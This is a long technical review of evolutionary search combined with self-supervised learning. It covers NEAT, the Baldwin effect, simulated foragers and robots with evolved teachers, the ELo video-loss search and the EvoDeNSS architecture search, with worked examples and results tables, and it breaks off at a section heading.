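# Evolutionary search combined with self-supervised learning: AI systems whose structure is changed automatically

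## What is searched, what is learned and what counts as structure

A neural network computes its output by passing numbers through layers of simple connected units. Its behaviour depends partly on its weights, the strengths of those connections, which training adjusts automatically. It also depends on the system's structure, which is everything that ordinary weight training leaves fixed. The structure consists of the layers and connections, the code of each block, the training objective and any larger program that the network works inside. The architecture is the part of the structure inside the network, made up of its layers, operations and connections.

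People have designed the structure of most AI systems by hand. Evolutionary search automates this work. A program copies existing designs, changes the copies, scores them and keeps some as parents for the next round. Self-supervised learning trains weights on targets computed from the data itself, without human labels. Vinhas, Correia and Machado (2025), in *Evolutionary algorithms meet self-supervised learning*, found 72 papers that combine the two and proposed calling the field evolutionary self-supervised learning. The count excludes evolutionary work on generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fakes and another tries to detect them, because an earlier survey covers it.

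### Evolutionary search

A search first needs an encoding, which is a way to write down a design. In *Evolving Artificial Neural Networks*, a review of the early work, Yao (1999) distinguishes direct encodings, which list every connection, from indirect encodings, which hold only a few parameters or growth rules that a program uses to work out the details and build the network. Mutation makes a small random change to a copy of an encoded design, and crossover combines parts of two parent designs into a child. Each design that the search produces and scores is called a candidate, and its score is called its fitness.

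Selection is the rule that uses fitness scores to decide which candidates become parents. *The Basics*, a chapter of the 2025 textbook *Neuroevolution* by Sebastian Risi, Yujin Tang, David Ha and Risto Miikkulainen, describes several selection rules. One picks a few candidates at random and takes the fittest of them. Another puts parents and children into a single pool and keeps the best.

Suppose a design consists of two numbers, the layer count and the number of units in each layer. Its fitness is the percentage of test images the network classifies correctly after training. The search starts with one parent, makes three children in each generation and keeps the best of the four. The scores here are invented.

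| Generation | Layers, units | Origin | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 16 | starting parent | 70 |
| 1 | 3, 16 | one more layer | 74 |
| 1 | 2, 8 | half the units | 61 |
| 1 | 2, 32 | twice the units | 72 |
| 2 | 3, 16 | parent, from generation 1 | 74 |
| 2 | 4, 16 | one more layer | 73 |
| 2 | 3, 8 | half the units | 66 |
| 2 | 3, 32 | twice the units | 79 |

The search trained seven networks and raised fitness from 70 to 79. The winner's lineage, the record of which candidate descended from which and by what change, has two steps. The first added a layer, and the second doubled the units per layer. The search had discarded a network with 32 units per layer in the first generation, so it had to find that width again in the second. Crossover could have avoided this repetition by combining the layer count of (3, 16) with the unit count of (2, 32) to produce the eventual winner, (3, 32).

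The search could not have produced a network with a connection that skips a layer, however, because this encoding cannot represent one. The search space is the set of designs that the permitted changes can reach, and in most systems people fix it before the search begins. How much variety to keep within that space is a matter of judgement. *Evolutionary Computing*, an overview of these algorithms, describes selection as a push toward quality and variation as a push toward novelty, and reports that little theory exists to guide practical design.

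### Self-supervised learning

Most networks learn by gradient descent. The training program measures the error (the loss) between the network's output and a target, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In supervised learning, people supply the targets, for instance by labelling photographs. Self-supervised learning takes the targets from the data itself.

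Language models learn by predicting the next word. Given "water boils at one hundred", the model assigns a probability to every word that might follow. The next word in the text, "degrees", is the target, and training raises its probability. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. Averaging the loss over a long text and taking the exponential gives the perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. A model that gives each correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words.

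In reconstruction, the network learns to reproduce its input. In an autoencoder, an encoder network compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers, and a decoder network rebuilds the image from that list. The loss is the difference between the original and the copy. Many versions first damage the input by adding noise or blanking out patches, so the network has to restore the original.

Methods that match two views start from two altered versions of one photograph, such as a crop and a recoloured copy. The network turns each version into a list of numbers, called its representation, and training makes the two lists more similar. If that were the only objective, the network could meet it perfectly by outputting the same list for every image, a useless solution known as collapse. SimCLR prevents collapse by pushing the representations of different images apart. Barlow Twins computes the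 correlation, across a batch of images, between every number in the first view's representation and every number in the second's. It then trains the network to bring the correlation to 1 for numbers in the same position and to 0 for all other pairs. A constant output can't meet this objective because a number that never varies doesn't correlate with anything.

A pretext task is the label-free task a network trains on, such as matching crops of photographs. It is rarely useful in itself. The downstream task is the one people care about and later use or test the network on. For example, a network might learn its representations from a million unlabelled photographs and then need only a few hundred labelled ones to recognise a plant disease. The distinction is less clear for large language models, because predicting text well is already close to what their users want.

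### How the two loops nest

In most systems that combine the two methods, an outer search changes the structure, and for each candidate an inner learning process trains the weights. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Neural Architecture Search with Dual Contrastive Learning*, write the nesting as a pair of equations:

α* = arg max over α in A of O(α, w*(α), D_eval)

w*(α) = arg max over w of O(α, w, D_train)

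A is the search space, α is one architecture in it, w stands for the weights and O measures performance. The lower equation describes training the weights of a given architecture on the training data. The upper one describes comparing the trained candidates on separate evaluation data and picking the best. Gradient descent works well for the lower equation but does not apply directly to the upper one, because a network can have three layers or four but nothing in between. Some methods get around this by training a weighted mixture of the options. Yao notes that the search is also harder because similar architectures may perform very differently and the measured performance of any one of them is noisy.

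*Evolutionary Neural Architecture Search*, another chapter of the same textbook, describes an experiment in which the outer loop evolves the nodes and connections while gradient descent sets the weights. The outer loop rewards both low error and few connections. Its fitness function is f = −E√(1 + rc), where E is the error after training, c is the number of connections and r is a constant that a person chooses before the search to set how heavily connections are penalized. With r at 0.01, a network with 10 connections and an error of 0.20 scores about −0.21, while one with 60 connections and an error of 0.19 scores about −0.24. This choice of r therefore favors the smaller network, even though its error is slightly higher.

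Fitness also depends on how the inner loop runs. The chapter points out that such a search favours networks that gradient descent can train easily under the chosen settings. With too few training steps or a bad learning rate, the search may discard a powerful architecture because training never found good weights for it. The outer loop scores each structure together with its training settings, so a ranking may not hold under different settings.

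The nesting also takes a lot of computation. In a typical calculation from Zhang and colleagues for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, training one candidate takes about 17 hours on one graphics processor, so a search of 1,000 candidates takes roughly 700 GPU-days. Researchers therefore often replace full training with a proxy score, a quicker measurement such as one from a short training run or a smaller dataset, and hope that it ranks the candidates in nearly the same order as full training would.

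### From NEAT to architecture search

In 1999 Yao reviewed existing work on the evolution of weights, architectures and learning rules. Three years later, Stanley and Miikkulainen's *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* presented NEAT, which starts with networks whose inputs connect directly to their outputs and grows them by mutation. Some mutations add a connection, and others split a connection and insert a node, with weights chosen so that behaviour changes little at first. Every new connection gets a serial number, which lets crossover match the corresponding parts of parents with different structures. Networks compete mainly with similar ones, so that new structure has time to become useful. On XOR, a function of two inputs that a network without hidden nodes cannot compute, NEAT succeeded in all 100 runs, after evaluating 4,755 networks on average. On the harder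 problem of balancing two poles on a moving cart, it needed 3,600 evaluations, while ESP, a method with fixed structures, needed 3,800, a difference that was not statistically significant. Growing the structure showed an advantage when the velocity readings were withheld, where NEAT needed 33,184 evaluations and ESP needed 169,466. Evolution also set the weights in NEAT, so it had an outer search but no inner learning.

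Several researchers combined NEAT-style search with gradient descent before deep learning. A 2016 version by David Ha, the experiment with the size penalty described above, caught the attention of Jeff Dean at Google, where a large programme of architecture search followed. By 2019 evolutionary searches had produced competitive image networks and an improved Transformer, the type of architecture used in language models. Some searches needed a lot of computation, such as LargeEvo, an early one that took about 2,750 GPU-days according to Zhang and colleagues. However, random search sometimes came within half a percent of the more sophisticated methods. *Evolutionary Neural Architecture Search* infers that much of the performance came from the hand-made building blocks, and notes that most networks in production still use traditional designs. These findings come from searches that mostly rearranged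 known parts, so they apply less to searches that can write new ones.

### Where the self-supervised signal enters

Vinhas and colleagues divide the 72 papers in their survey into those that use evolution to adjust the data, architecture or training procedure of a self-supervised learner, and those that use self-supervised learning to do part of the evolutionary search. *Self-Supervised Evolutionary Learning of Neurodynamic Progression and Identity Manifolds from EEG* (2026), a paper on brain recordings, argues that work of the first kind has tuned the configuration of self-supervised learning but has not changed its target. This is mostly fair, although GenNAS, a system in the survey, evolves the artificial signals that its networks learn to reproduce.

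The division is too coarse for understanding an individual system, so it helps to ask where the self-supervised signal enters. There are four possible places, and a single system may use several.

Self-supervised learning can train the weights of each candidate network. EvoDeNSS, which evolves image networks, uses Barlow Twins for this, and Primer, which searches for a better language-model block, uses next-word prediction. Such a search may still use labels outside the weight training. EvoDeNSS, for example, selects parents by their accuracy on a labelled downstream task.

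The self-supervised signal can also serve as the fitness measure. Several searches for autoencoders keep the designs that best reconstruct images held back from training. This requires no labels and no second round of training for each candidate, but it optimises the pretext task, which may differ from the intended task. Vinhas and colleagues note that some pretext tasks, such as predicting the angle of a rotated image, give an accuracy that can be compared across candidates, whereas Barlow Twins gives only a loss. They consider such validation losses an unreliable guide.

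A third use is to pretrain the component that makes the changes. Random mutation contains no information about what good designs look like, and a pretrained model can supply some. In one study that the survey covers, Thakkar and colleagues trained autoencoders on the levels of a computer game and then used them as the mutation step in a search for new levels. A language model trained to predict the next word in a large amount of text can do the same job for code by reading a parent's program and writing an altered version. A language model used this way is called the proposer.

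Finally, self-supervision can pretrain a model that predicts fitness, so the search doesn't have to train every candidate. Zhang and colleagues treat the architectures in the search space as unlabelled data. Their predictor first learns to represent architectures similarly when information flows through them in similar ways. They then train a limited number of candidates in full and teach the predictor to rank them in pairs. Since n scored candidates give n(n − 1) ordered pairs, 200 full trainings would yield 39,800 comparisons. The reported improvement over the best earlier methods is small, between 0.05 and 0.39 percentage points of accuracy on standard benchmarks. In descriptions of such systems, "self-supervised" refers only to the predictor's pretraining, and the finished network may be an ordinary classifier trained on human labels.

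### Three meanings of "evolves its own structure"

Yao described evolving networks as "systems that can change their architectures and learning rules appropriately without human intervention". Similar descriptions remain common, and they cover arrangements that differ in what makes the changes.

In NEAT, EvoDeNSS and Primer, an outside program redesigns a network, which takes no part in the process. The program keeps an encoded description of the network, alters a copy and builds a new network from it. The structure stops changing when the search ends, so anyone examining the result can study a single network with a fixed structure.

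Other systems use a model to design networks. The model may read the results of earlier candidates and write the code for the next one, while its own weights and code do not change. Its training influences which parts of the design space the search explores, so an explanation of the result has to include the model, which is usually far larger and less transparent than the networks it designs.

A system edits itself only when the changes apply to the program that makes them. The usual example is a coding agent, which consists of a language model and a scaffold, the program that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. The agent rewrites the scaffold's code, and the new version carries out the next round of work, including the next rewrite. This self-modification is often limited, because the language model's weights may stay the same throughout. But the structure can keep changing while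 the system is in use, so inspecting one version gives evidence about that version only.

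## Evolving the learning signal: simulated foragers and video networks

The training objective is part of a system's structure, and a search can change it while leaving every layer and connection in place. In small simulations of foraging creatures, which began in the 1990s, evolution first chose starting weights that suited a given learning task, and later produced the learning targets as well. ELo, a much larger video system that Google researchers published in 2020, uses evolution to set how much each of its many self-supervised losses counts. In all of these systems, people chose the network's layout, and the search did not change it.

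### How learning can steer evolution

In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed that learning can steer the evolution of a species even though animals don't pass on what they learn. An animal that inherits part of a useful trait will survive and leave offspring if it can learn the rest. Learning gives value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless (Houghton, 2024, *Cooperation as well as learning*). Selection therefore favours inherited starting points from which learning succeeds, which is called the Baldwin effect.

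Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, turned the idea into a small computer model. Each simulated organism has a network with 20 possible connections and one gene for each connection. Unlike in the later systems, the genes decide which connections exist. A gene with the value 1 puts the connection in, 0 leaves it out, and ? installs a switch that the organism can set during its life. Only one of the 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible wirings helps the organism reproduce, and all the others are equally useless. The organism learns only by trying random switch settings, and it stops if it finds the good wiring.

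Without learning, an organism with 19 correct genes does no better than one with none, so selection cannot favor organisms that are nearly correct. With learning, an organism that has 10 correct genes and 10 switches has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success on each trial. With 15 correct genes and 5 switches, the chance is 1 in 32. Organisms with more correct genes tend to find the good wiring earlier in life and so gain more from it, although a single gene fixed at the wrong value rules out success. The simulated population with learning found the good wiring after producing far fewer than 2²⁰ organisms, while the same search without learning never found it.

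The population did not fix every gene, because an organism with only a few switches left to learn sets them correctly within a few trials and gains little from inheriting the correct settings. Hinton and Nowlan also limited their claim to problems that are hard for evolution to search without learning, and they designed their own problem as an extreme case. Keesing and Stork (1990), in *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, evolved networks for pattern recognition and found that evolution was slow both with no learning and with too much. Too much learning probably slows evolution because it can make up for any starting point, so good and bad genes end up with similar scores.

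### Foragers that learn to predict

In Hinton and Nowlan's model, learning and selection have the same goal. Nolfi, Elman and Parisi (1994), in *Learning and Evolution in Neural Networks*, gave them different goals. Their simulated foragers reproduced according to how much food they ate, but during life they learned to predict where the nearest food would be after their next move. This was self-supervised learning, since the next sensor reading supplied the target.

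In the set-up that Nolfi and Floreano (1999) describe in *Learning and Evolution*, a forager moves around a grid and eats any food it steps on. Its network receives the angle and distance of the nearest food and the action the forager is about to take, and passes them through seven hidden units to two pairs of outputs. One pair encodes the next action: turn left, turn right, step forward or stay still. The other pair predicts the next angle and distance. After each move, the program compares the prediction with the new reading and adjusts the weights by gradient descent. This changes the weights leading into the hidden units, which both pairs of outputs share, so learning to predict also changes how the forager moves.

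In each generation, the best 20 of 100 foragers leave five copies each. Each copy inherits the weights its parent was born with, without any changes from learning, and mutation then alters five of those weights at random.

Populations that learned ate more on average than populations that did not, although their best foragers were no better. Evolved foragers predicted no better at birth than the first generation, but they learned to predict better from the same experience. Nolfi, Elman and Parisi explained the benefit by a "dynamic correlation" between predicting and finding food. Two newborn foragers might eat equally well if their weights never changed, but the weight changes that improve prediction might happen to improve food-finding in only one of them. That forager eats more over its life and leaves more copies, so selection gradually favors starting weights from which learning to predict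 also improves food-finding.

Inman Harvey, another researcher in the field, proposed a more mundane explanation. Selection this strict fills the population with near-copies of one good forager, each damaged by a few mutations. For geometrical reasons, training a damaged network on almost any task can move its weights part of the way back towards their values before mutation. This would raise the population's average performance but not that of the best forager, as was observed.

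In *A Note on Learning and Evolution in Neural Networks*, Carse and Oreland rebuilt the simulation to test both accounts. They took the best forager from each of 20 runs with learning and 20 without, then measured how much food it and its mutated copies ate with prediction learning switched on and off.

| Population the foragers came from | Intact, learning off | Intact, learning on | Mutated, learning off | Mutated, learning on |
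|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved without learning | 674 | 242 | 351 | 192 |
| Evolved with learning | 490 | 646 | 315 | 406 |

These results count against Harvey's account. If learning repaired mutations, it should have helped the mutated foragers from populations that had never learned, but it cut their intake from 351 to 192. The foragers evolved with learning show the match between tasks that Nolfi and his colleagues described, since their intake was 646 with learning and 490 without.

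But this match doesn't seem to explain the higher average. Before mutation, offspring ate equally well whether or not their population learned, and the gap appeared only after mutation. Carse and Oreland tentatively suggest that learning weeds out fragile foragers. The program rounds each action output to 0 or 1, so a small change in the weights can push an output of 0.51 below the threshold and change a left turn to a right turn. A forager with many outputs this close to the threshold does badly if its weights shift during life. Selection then removes it, and the survivors withstand mutation better. Carse and Oreland support this explanation with their finding that the outputs of foragers evolved with learning lay further from the threshold.

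### Agents that inherit their own teacher

People chose prediction as the foragers' learning task, but Nolfi and Parisi later let evolution choose the learning targets. In a 1997 experiment that Nolfi and Floreano describe, a small wheeled robot had to explore an arena whose walls were either dark or bright, which affected how soon its infrared sensors detected them. Its network had two motor outputs and two teaching outputs, all fed by the same sensors. At every step, the program adjusted the motor weights to bring the motor outputs closer to the teaching outputs. Evolution set the initial motor weights and the teaching weights, which stayed constant during the robot's life.

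Robots that learned in this way outperformed robots evolved without learning, although they were worse at birth. Randomising either set of inherited weights destroyed the benefit. Performance also fell when the researchers drove the wheels directly with the teaching outputs. The evolved targets therefore helped by changing one particular set of starting weights, not by describing good driving, and examining the teaching outputs alone would have given a wrong idea of how the robot would come to behave.

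*Evolving Self-supervised Neural Networks* (Le, 2019) uses the same division of labour in a world where agents live together. Twenty agents share a square plane with 60 items of food and poison. Food raises an agent's energy by 1 and poison lowers it by 1, and their overlapping colour codes make them hard to tell apart. Each agent has two networks of the same shape, with 7 inputs, 10 hidden units and 5 outputs, one for each possible movement. One network, the action module, controls the agent. The other, the reinforcement module, receives the same inputs and outputs the targets that the action module learns to match at every step. Gradient descent changes only the action module, while evolution supplies the reinforcement module and the action module's starting weights.

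Le compared evolution without learning, evolution with self-teaching, and self-teaching from new random weights in every generation. Each run lasted 100 generations of 5,000 steps, and Le averaged the results over 30 runs on each of four maps. Agents start out facing the food on map A, the poison on map B, and neither on maps C and D.

The group with both evolution and self-teaching collected the most energy on every map. On map A, its best agent finished about 60 units ahead of the best agent under evolution alone, and its average agent about 40 ahead. The gap was smaller on map B. On maps C and D, the agents that evolved without learning ate nothing. Agents that taught themselves from random weights averaged close to zero energy on every map, although the best of them gained a little.

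The failures on maps C and D resemble the flat landscape in Hinton and Nowlan's model. An agent that can't learn repeats the same movement while it senses nothing, and if no agent reaches food, selection has no differences to act on. Almost any change to the weights during life could break the repetition. The best of the agents that taught themselves from random weights did slightly better on these maps than evolution alone, so part of the advantage there may come from more varied movement rather than good teaching. Le's comparison can't separate the two, because the group without evolution lacked both an inherited teacher and inherited starting weights.

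An evolved teacher also only has to work during the trials that the search scores. In *Robustness in the long run*, Godzik, Schoenauer and Sebag rebuilt the 1997 robots in simulation. The search had scored each robot over 10 epochs, short trials that ended when the robot reached a target, hit a wall or used up 500 steps. When the best robots ran for 1,000 epochs with the teaching still active, they hit a wall in about 400 epochs on average. One began crashing right after the tenth epoch, and even the most reliable crashed 142 times.

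Godzik and colleagues then replaced the evolved targets with prediction of the next sensor readings. In 8 of 11 runs, the best robot never crashed in 1,000 epochs or in a longer test of up to 50,000. In the other three, it began hitting dark walls after 700 to 800 epochs. They argue that the real sensor reading corrects the prediction at every step, for as long as the robot runs, whereas nothing outside the robot corrects an evolved target. The comparison is imperfect because they could not fully reproduce the 1997 results, scores depended heavily on where the robot started, and the predicting robots had hidden layers that the self-teaching ones lacked. Still, the difference is large, and a tester who watched the self-teaching robots for only 10 epochs could have missed the problem.

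### ELo: evolving a mixture of losses

Piergiovanni, Angelova and Ryoo (2020), in *Evolving Losses for Unsupervised Video Representation Learning*, wanted to train a network without labelled clips to turn raw video into representations useful for recognising human actions. Video offers many pretext tasks, such as rebuilding a frame, predicting future frames, detecting whether frames are shuffled or running backwards, and judging whether a sound and a picture come from the same moment. It was unclear which tasks would help and how to weight them, so the researchers used a search to decide.

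ELo trains a separate network for each form of the data: colour video, greyscale video, audio and optical flow, which records how things move between frames. The combined loss is:

L = Σₘ Σₜ λₘ,ₜ Lₘ,ₜ + Σ_d λ_d L_d

Here Lₘ,ₜ is the loss on task t for data of form m. Each L_d is a distillation loss, which measures the distance between the activity in one layer of the colour network and that in a layer of another network. Reducing it passes information about sound or motion into the colour network, the only one the researchers keep at the end. The λs are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much each loss counts, and each candidate in the search is a complete set of λs.

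The combined loss can't serve as the fitness, since setting every λ to 0 would reduce it to 0. The researchers needed a separate measure and wanted one that required no labels. For each candidate, the program trains a small network on 100,000 unlabelled YouTube clips for 10,000 steps. It then runs a set of clips through the colour network, groups their representations into k clusters and checks only how large the clusters are. In big labelled video collections a few actions are very common and most are rare, roughly as Zipf's law describes. Under that law, the i-th largest of k classes has the share

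qᵢ = 1 / (iˢ · H), where H = 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + … + 1/kˢ

and s is a constant. (The formula as printed in the paper omits iˢ, without which every class would have the same share.) The fitness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observed shares p and the Zipf shares q:

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The divergence is 0 when the two distributions match, and lower is better. With four clusters and s = 1, Zipf's law gives shares of 48, 24, 16 and 12 percent. A candidate that produces four equal clusters has a divergence of 0.14, so it ranks below one that produces clusters of 50, 25, 15 and 10 percent, which has a divergence of 0.003.

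This measure does not depend on what the clusters contain. A network that sorted clips by brightness would score as well as one that sorted them by action if the cluster sizes were right. However, when Piergiovanni and colleagues compared 100 losses, they found a correlation of 0.93 between this fitness and a score based on labelled clips. That is strong support, but a search selects for extreme scores, where a correlation measured over 100 candidates is a weaker guide. The measure also relies indirectly on human labelling, because the researchers took the expected distribution from labelled collections.

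They tried two evolutionary algorithms. Tournament selection changes one λ of a good candidate to a random value. CMA-ES draws whole sets of λs from a bell-shaped distribution and, after each round, shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the sets that scored well. On HMDB51, a standard action-recognition dataset, the best loss from 2,000 rounds of tournament selection led to an accuracy of 61.4 percent, and the best from 250 rounds of CMA-ES led to 67.4. Random search, which tries many random mixtures and keeps the best, reached 52.4 in 2,000 rounds, while the average random loss gave 31.2. So random search accounts for 21 of the 36 points between the average random loss and the best evolved one, and evolution added the other 15. Scoring one candidate took four hours on eight graphics processors, so 2,000 candidates would take 64,000 processor-hours, compared with about 4,600 for training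 the final network.

The table shows percent accuracy on HMDB51 and a similar dataset, UCF101, after further training on their labelled clips. ImageNet is a large set of labelled photographs, and Kinetics contains more than 200,000 labelled videos.

| Pretraining | HMDB51 | UCF101 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 63.1 |
| Detecting shuffled frames only | 28.4 | – |
| Matching sound to picture only | 40.2 | – |
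| ImageNet, with labels | 49.8 | 84.5 |
| ELo without distillation | 53.7 | 84.2 |
| ELo | 67.4 | 93.8 |
| ELo with a fitness based on labels | 67.8 | 94.1 |
| Kinetics, with labels | 74.3 | 95.1 |

ELo outperformed pretraining on labelled photographs and any single hand-designed task. It also beat AVTS, the strongest earlier self-supervised method in the comparison, which reached 61.6 and 89.0. On HMDB51, it was about 7 points behind Kinetics pretraining. Using a fitness measure without labels lowered the score by less than half a point. Distillation accounted for nearly 14 points on HMDB51, but the researchers supplied that idea and the search only decided how strongly to apply it.

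### Reading an evolved objective

Later researchers have applied evolution to other parts of the learning signal. Vinhas and colleagues describe work by Barrett and colleagues that evolves augmentations, the alterations that turn one photograph into two views. These alterations help determine what a network learns to ignore. If the two views often differ in colour, for example, colour is a poor guide to which views belong together. The search chose the alterations and their strength by accuracy on a labelled downstream task, and a broader version also evolved the choice of self-supervised algorithm. GenNAS evolves artificial signals for networks to reproduce. The researchers test these signals on a small group of architectures, then reuse the best ones with other architectures. An evolved signal may have no meaning that a person could describe, unlike a task such as predicting the next frame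 of a video.

An auditor can't tell from the designers' stated goal what the network in a system like these was trained to do. ELo was meant to recognise actions, but the search selected for cluster sizes, and the weights were trained on a mixture of losses that no person had chosen. An auditor would need that mixture, which in ELo is at least a list of numbers. Piergiovanni and colleagues report that the search gave a very low λ to detecting shuffled colour frames and a high one to matching sound to picture. But a high λ does not show that a task had much influence, because the losses are on different scales. To determine each task's influence, the auditor would have to measure how much its loss contributed to the weight changes during training.

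Self-teaching agents are harder to audit because their objective is itself a network whose targets depend on what the agent senses. An auditor would have to test the teaching network together with the starting weights it evolved with, across the range of situations the agent might meet. The test would also have to run well beyond the lifetime scored during the search, since the robots that Godzik and colleagues studied had performed well within that period.

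## Evolving image networks that train without labels: EvoDeNSS

In the foragers and in ELo, evolution shaped what a network learned after people had fixed its layout. For EvoDeNSS, Vinhas, Correia and Machado (2024), in *Towards evolution of Deep Neural Networks through contrastive Self-Supervised learning*, instead fixed the self-supervised objective and let evolution design the network that trains on it. Evolution searches among convolutional networks, which process an image by sliding small filters across it. It also sets some details of the training, such as the learning rate and batch size.

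### Writing a network as a list of choices

EvoDeNSS takes its encoding from DENSER, an earlier system that Assuncao developed in a doctoral thesis after finding existing grammar-based encodings unsuitable for networks with many layers. The encoding has two levels. The outer level is an ordered list of modules, each either a layer or a group of training settings. The inner level contains the details of each module, selected from the options listed in a set of rules called a grammar.

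*NERO-Net* (Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço, 2026), which describes a later system with the same kind of encoding, prints its grammar in full. One rule describes a block that shrinks the image. The block has between 16 and 256 filters, one of two activation functions, and either average or maximum pooling, which replaces neighbouring values with their average or maximum. An encoded design stores one set of choices, such as 64 filters and average pooling. Mutation can switch the pooling to maximum or draw a new number of filters, but it can't produce 300 filters or a third kind of pooling.

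People write the grammar, and it can also make some designs more likely than others. In NERO-Net, the rule that picks a block lists the main convolutional block twice and the shrinking block once, so a random choice picks the main block two times in three. Reading the grammar can therefore help a good deal in predicting the outcome of such a search before it trains any networks.

### One parent, trained again in every generation

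EvoDeNSS uses a (1 + λ) evolution strategy, in which the fittest of one parent and its λ mutated children becomes the next parent. Crossover needs two parents, so all variation comes from mutation. Mutation has a 25 percent chance of adding a layer and the same chance of removing one. Other mutations change a choice within a module or, with a 3 percent chance, give the candidate more training time.

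A population of six limits the computation the search needs, but it also makes every child a variation on the same design. To make up for some of the lost diversity, the program retrains the parent from new random weights in the next generation.

Retraining also makes comparing parent and child fairer, because one architecture can reach quite different accuracies from different starting weights. Suppose a parent averages 60 percent but once scored 64 by luck. If the program kept that score, a child that averages 62 would usually lose. After retraining, the parent will probably score closer to 60, and the better child has a good chance of winning. But a good parent can also lose its place after one unlucky training run, so the best fitness can fall from one generation to the next. Candidates inherit a design without its weights, so nothing an ancestor learned from the images carries over to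 the final network.

### The Barlow Twins loss

Each candidate consists of an encoder, which evolution designs, followed by a projector, a small network that people designed and that the program uses only during self-supervised training. The program makes the two views by shifting and flipping the image and changing or removing its colours, then passes both through the encoder and projector. The loss is:

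L = Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cᵢⱼ²

Here Cᵢⱼ is the correlation between the i-th number for the first view and the j-th number for the second. The first sum covers numbers in the same position. The second covers all other pairs and is small when different numbers carry different information. The weight λ, which has nothing to do with the λ children above, sets how much the second sum counts, and Vinhas and colleagues set it to 0.0078125, or 1/128. (Their printed formula leaves out the condition j ≠ i, without which the second sum would penalise the very correlations that the first sum rewards.)

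Take a network that outputs only two numbers, with these invented correlations:

| | Second view, number 1 | Second view, number 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First view, number 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| First view, number 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The first sum is (1 − 0.9)² + (1 − 0.8)² = 0.05. The second is 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.13, which becomes about 0.001 when multiplied by λ. The loss is therefore about 0.051.

If the network instead outputs the same number twice and the alterations never affect it, all four correlations are 1, so the first term is 0 and the loss is 2/128, or about 0.016. This is lower than before, even though the second number is useless. The small λ makes sense only for longer lists, because n numbers have n correlations on the diagonal of the table and n(n − 1) off it. With 1,024 identical numbers, the second term would be 1,024 × 1,023 / 128 = 8,184, far more than the 1,024 that the first term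 would add if the two views had nothing in common.

Vinhas and colleagues chose Barlow Twins because it is simple and reportedly works with smaller batches than some competing methods, which matters when training on a single graphics processor.

### Accuracy in the four conditions

The experiment used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. The candidates learned either with Barlow Twins or from labels, with either 10 or 100 percent of the labels in the training portion available. Under Barlow Twins, the encoder always trained on 35,000 unlabelled images, and the percentage of labels affected only a single final layer, which turns the encoder's output into a class.

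Vinhas and colleagues ran each of the four conditions ten times for 75 generations. Each candidate trained for two minutes, unless a rare mutation extended its training. The self-supervised candidates then needed another 30 passes over the labelled images to train the final layer. Each run trained about 450 candidates, which would take about 15 hours at two minutes each. The self-supervised runs took two days on average, and much of the extra time probably went to training and scoring the final layer. The supervised runs took less than a day.

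The table shows the accuracy of the best network from each run on the test images, which the search had not used.

| Weight training | Labels | Mean accuracy (%) | Spread | Best run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 10% | 66.86 | ± 3.53 | 71.63 |
| Supervised | 10% | 66.53 | ± 2.83 | 69.59 |
| Barlow Twins | 100% | 68.35 | ± 5.73 | 77.41 |
| Supervised | 100% | 84.67 | ± 1.67 | 86.89 |

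With 10 percent of the labels, the two methods were indistinguishable, because they differed by a third of a point while the runs varied by about three points. With all the labels, supervised training was 16 points ahead.

The extra labels raised the supervised mean by 18 points and the self-supervised mean by only 1.5. Vinhas and colleagues take this as a sign that self-supervised evolution works better when labels are scarce. This is true in a limited sense, but the experiment's design made this result likely. In the self-supervised runs, the extra labels trained only one small layer, which 3,500 images may train almost as well as 35,000.

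The self-supervised runs might have done better with more time. Their fitness was still rising at the end, while the supervised runs with few labels had levelled off. Self-supervised training also generally needs more passes over the data than supervised training, so a two-minute limit probably hurts it more.

### How labelled data affected depth

The best supervised networks began with about five layers, whether the program used all the labels or a tenth of them. By the last generation, they averaged 11.7 layers with all the labels and 8.2 with a tenth. The self-supervised networks had similar numbers of layers throughout, whichever share of the labels the program used. Since mutation added and removed layers equally often, the growth in depth probably came from selection.

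Overfitting is a plausible reason why the supervised networks differed, though Vinhas and colleagues don't test it. A deep network that trains on 3,500 images can memorise them and do badly on others, so selection is less likely to keep extra layers. The self-supervised encoders had 35,000 images in both conditions, so the selection pressure against extra layers stayed the same. If this is right, evolved depth depends on how much data trains the weights, and the number of labels helps to predict depth only when the weights are trained on labelled images. One test would be to cut the unlabelled images to 3,500 and see whether the self-supervised networks become shallower too.

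The training method also seemed to affect which layers the search chose. In the supervised runs, the number of batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through a network, rose along with the number of convolutional layers. In the self-supervised runs, it lagged behind the number of convolutional layers, most clearly with 10 percent of the labels, although the grammar had the same rules for both types of layer.

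Ten runs provide only limited support for these findings. The layer counts are averages without a spread, and two networks with eight layers may have little else in common. The finding that the self-supervised networks stayed similar is the weaker part of the result, because so few runs could easily miss a real difference. Depth also depends on the two-minute limit, which works against networks that train slowly. Vinhas and colleagues acknowledge that the self-supervised and supervised depths can't be compared directly, because only the supervised search could add fully connected layers, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer.

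*Self-supervised Neural Architecture Search for Multimodal Deep Neural Networks* (Suzuki and Ono, 2025) gives some support to the EvoDeNSS findings, but only on the point that scarce labels change the structure when the search relies on them to train the weights. Suzuki and Ono looked for the best way to join an image network and a text network that together classify films by genre. Instead of evolution, they used gradient descent on a weighted mixture of the options, guided by a self-supervised loss. Without any labels, their search usually drew on the same early layers of the two networks as a label-guided search that had all the labels. With only 1 percent of the labels, the label-guided search often produced structures that ignored the text. After full training with labels, the structures found without labels scored 62.46 on F1, a measure of classification quality out of 100, against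 62.92 for the label-guided ones. Suzuki and Ono judged the similarity of the structures by inspecting typical examples and did not measure it.

### Labels in the selection

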